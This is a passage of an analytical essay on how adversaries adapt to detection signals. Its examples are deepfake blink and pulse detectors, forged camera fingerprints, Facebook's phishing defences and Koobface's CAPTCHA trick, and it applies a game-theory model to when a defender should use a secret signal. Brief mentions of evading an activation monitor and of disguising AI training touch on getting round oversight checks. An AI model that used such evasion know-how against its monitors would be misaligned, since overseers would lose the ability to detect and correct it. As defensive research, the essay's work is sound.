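Schneier and Communications of the ACM both rely on Lyu for how soon fakes began to blink, so their accounts count as one source.

The lab figures measured in years mostly reflect when researchers became interested in an attack. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) gives 2005, not 2006, as the date of the first computational method for matching photographs to cameras, so the 2007 study of forged camera fingerprints came one or two years later, depending on which date is used. The basic attack requires little more than averaging and addition, so a motivated forger could have carried it out much sooner.

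### Four ways a signal stops working

An adversary can model a signal and reproduce it, for example by copying a camera's fingerprint into another picture. Goljan and colleagues note that the forger also has to get the strength right, because a fingerprint that is too weak fails the match and one that is too strong looks suspicious. In their experiments, the forger set the strength by comparing the forgery with a picture of similar content from the victim's camera. This kind of adversary has to know about the signal, so keeping it secret can delay them.

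Better tools can also reproduce a signal as a by-product, as face-swap programs did with the pulse. Keeping pulse detectors secret would not have prevented this. Blinking may be another example. Lyu noted in *Detecting deepfake videos in the blink of an eye* that forgers could add blinks by training on video. A forger who switched to video to get smoother movement would have fixed the blinking by accident.

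In payment fraud, many adversaries switched to persuading customers to make the payment themselves. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a similar trick. When Facebook asked a computer infected with the malware Koobface to solve a CAPTCHA, Koobface showed the puzzle to the computer's owner with a warning that the system would shut down unless they solved it. Many people complied, so Koobface passed the test about as often as a human would.

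Finally, the detector may have been measuring something other than its intended signal, like the pulse detectors that responded to flicker. Harraq tested one of these on eight face-swap methods. Its AUC was between 0.945 and 1.000 for six of them but only 0.604 for the original Celeb-DF fakes, whose makers had designed their program to reduce flicker, which apparently defeated the detector. Heavy video compression also lowered a similar detector's AUC on talking faces from 0.998 to 0.857, so an ordinary upload might weaken the signal without any effort by the forger.

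A falling detection rate doesn't show which of these has happened. If fakes made by people with no interest in the detector also pass, better tools are a more likely explanation than deliberate imitation. Displacement shows up only in total losses. Control tests, such as running a pulse detector on the background, reveal whether a detector is measuring the wrong thing.

### Publication, feedback and cost

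Stein and colleagues divide a contest with attackers into four phases. An attack runs until the company detects it, then continues while the company builds a response. Once the response works, the attacker may take some time to notice, and then has to change the attack. In one phishing campaign, attackers used stolen accounts to trick more people into revealing their passwords, and Facebook's system detected it in its eighth hour.

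In this scheme, feedback helps an attacker notice a detector faster, publication helps them work out what to change, and a signal that is easy to fake takes less time to get around. Suppose noticing takes two days, working out the signal takes ten and faking it takes 60. Publication that removes the ten days shortens adaptation by only 14%, or by 77% if faking takes one day. Publication should therefore cut adaptation time by the largest share when signals are easy to fake.

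Blinking fits this explanation well, because the research was public and the fix needed only different training pictures. The digit test doesn't fit, because it is public and easy to pass, yet there is no reliable record of a fraudster adapting to it. The lack of a record is weak evidence that nobody has, since an auditor has no reason to look further at a ledger that passes. Payment fraudsters found other methods even though banks rarely publish their scoring formulas. Adversaries can therefore adapt to a signal that hasn't been published, and these cases can't show how much publication speeds them up.

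The evidence that feedback speeds adaptation is stronger, but it comes mainly from comparisons within experiments. Malware writers in the lab evaded a detector when they used its verdicts to choose their changes, but random changes failed. Attackers who practised on an activation monitor with the wrong secret key gained nothing from the practice. Feedback alone is not enough. Anyone can run a digit test or a camera-matching program at home as often as they like, but neither has a documented adaptation time in the field.

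Facebook tried to slow attackers down by taking feedback away. Attackers could still see the messages they had sent from a suspected phishing account, but the intended victims could not. Stein and colleagues expected this to delay the attackers' response, but they did not report how long attackers took to respond with and without the measure.

Their account also gives the clearest field example of the cost of adapting. Phishers first sent messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers inserted punctuation, HTML code and images, which cost almost nothing. Facebook then used features of the sender's internet address, and the attackers had to use proxy servers and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. This defeated that attack, but other phishers used the same kinds of networks to log in to stolen accounts, despite the higher cost.

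Defenders can sometimes make it harder for adversaries to adapt. The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* describes invisible noise that Lyu's group added to photographs. The noise causes programs that collect faces from the web to miss real faces and find false ones in the background, which leaves forgers with worse training data. The article gives no evidence that this has slowed any forgers.

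Laboratory experiments are poor tests of cost because researchers don't need their fakes to be profitable. The researchers who disguised AI training could accept a large slowdown because they had no deadline for delivering a model. Motive may also matter more than any of the three explanations. Few people gain from framing a stranger with a photograph, whereas a payment fraudster makes money from every successful fraud.

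The cases are too few and too different to show why the speeds differ. Even if publication, feedback and cost could each only be high or low, there would be eight combinations. The table has field evidence of timing for only two cases, one of which concerns displacement rather than imitation. A large platform could run a better test by hiding its responses from a randomly chosen half of the attacking groups and comparing how long each half took to change. It would have to assign whole groups rather than individual attackers, because attackers who share information could otherwise compare results.

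### When to use a secret signal

Each use of a secret signal may reveal it, but a defender who saves it lets through harm that it could have prevented.

Intelligence services have long had the same problem. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, examined when to risk a cracked code, a spy or a double agent, and when to save it for a more important occasion. During the Second World War, Britain read German messages through a codebreaking operation called Ultra. One historian claimed that Britain left Coventry exposed to a German air raid to protect Ultra, but Axelrod notes that two others disputed this.

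A dice game in the same article shows that a player can be too eager or too patient. Its results match a game that costs $3.50 a roll and pays $3 for each spot on the roll at which the player stops. On average, stopping after the first roll wins $7, waiting for a three or more wins $8.25, and waiting for a six loses $3 because the player pays for too many rolls.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this reasoning to secret ways of breaking into computers. Their model uses three main quantities:

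- **Persistence**, P, is the chance that an unused resource still works in the next period.
- **Stealth**, S, is the chance that it still works after the owner uses it.
- The **threshold**, T, is the lowest stakes at which the owner will use it.

The owner knows the current stakes but only the likelihood of future ones. Write p for the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, G for the average gain when they do, and w for the value today of one unit of gain in the next period. The value of the resource is

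V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that gives the highest V. High persistence favours waiting, because the resource will probably still be there later. Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. High stealth favours using the resource now, because the owner will probably be able to use it again.

Suppose a bank discovers that a gang's software leaves an odd delay between keystrokes. Each month, this delay exposes one fraudulent payment, which is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 thousand euros. Even if the bank does nothing, the gang may change its software for other reasons, so the delay has a 90% chance of still being there next month (P = 0.9). If the bank blocks the payment, that chance falls to 50% (S = 0.5). Discounting makes little difference over a few months, so w can be 1.

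The formula then divides the average gain per month by the chance of losing the signal each month. If the bank acts only on payments of at least 16,000 euros, it acts in one month out of three and saves an average of 24,000 euros each time, or 8,000 per month. Its monthly chance of losing the signal is one-third of 50% plus two-thirds of 10%, or about 23.3%. Dividing 8,000 by 0.233 gives about 34,300 euros.

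The table gives the signal's value in thousands of euros for this case and two others. In the second case, the bank hides its response, for example by delaying the payment instead of refusing it. In the third, the gang updates its software often, so the signal probably won't last long anyway.

| Bank acts on payments of at least | P = 0.9, S = 0.5 | Hidden response: P = 0.9, S = 0.8 | Frequent updates: P = 0.6, S = 0.5 |
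|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros | 21.0 | 52.5 | 21.0 |
| 2,000 euros | 23.8 | 56.4 | 21.4 |
| 4,000 euros | 27.3 | 60.0 | 21.4 |
| 8,000 euros | 31.1 | 62.2 | 20.7 |
| 16,000 euros | 34.3 | 60.0 | 18.5 |
| 32,000 euros | 32.0 | 45.7 | 12.8 |

In the first case, the bank does best to act on the signal only for payments of at least 16,000 euros. Hiding its response lowers that threshold to 8,000 euros and nearly doubles the signal's value. When the gang updates often, the bank gains little by saving the signal, so it can act on payments of almost any size.

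Even with the best threshold, some customers are defrauded. In the first case, the signal lasts 4.3 months on average, and during that time the bank lets through about 10,700 euros of fraud that it could have stopped. The model counts only the total, so it leaves out whether it is acceptable for the bank to make some customers bear a loss to protect others later.

A defender would also have to estimate persistence and stealth, which is difficult. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years, people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two browsers, which suggests high persistence for an attacker who holds such a flaw. There is no comparable figure for detection signals, and the lab times in the first table are a poor substitute.

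Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to several historical cases. In 2010, China controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics. It stopped exporting them during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had used a resource with high persistence and low stealth too early. Cases like this illustrate the model but are weak tests of it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the persistence and stealth after they knew what had happened.

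Unlike a break-in method, a secret detector can stop working without its owner noticing. An attacker whose method has stopped working finds out at the next attempt, but a bank whose signal has stopped working sees fewer alarms, which looks just like a fall in fraud. The bank could go on saving the signal for an important case long after the gang's activity had stopped showing the odd delay that the signal detects.

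The model also assumes that the owner's choices don't affect the stakes. If a gang notices that only its large payments fail, it can split 16,000 euros into two payments of 8,000. The bank would then have revealed its threshold but not the signal. But a gang that doesn't know the threshold learns little from a run of successful small payments about whether a large one will pass.

The model also omits false alarms. A bank that blocks an innocent customer's payment gains nothing, annoys the customer, and may still draw attention to the check.

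Finally, a resource in this model never recovers once its owner loses it, but some detectors have a secret part that the defender can replace. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* (2026) models a network with decoy computers that the defender rearranges at regular intervals. After t days, an attacker can identify the real computers with probability 1 − e^(−κt), where κ is how fast the attacker learns, and each rearrangement resets that probability to zero. If κ is 0.1 per day, the probability averages 68% when the defender rearranges the network every 30 days and 28% when it does so every seven. A video-call app can also change its vibration pattern, but the bank can't change the delay in the gang's software.
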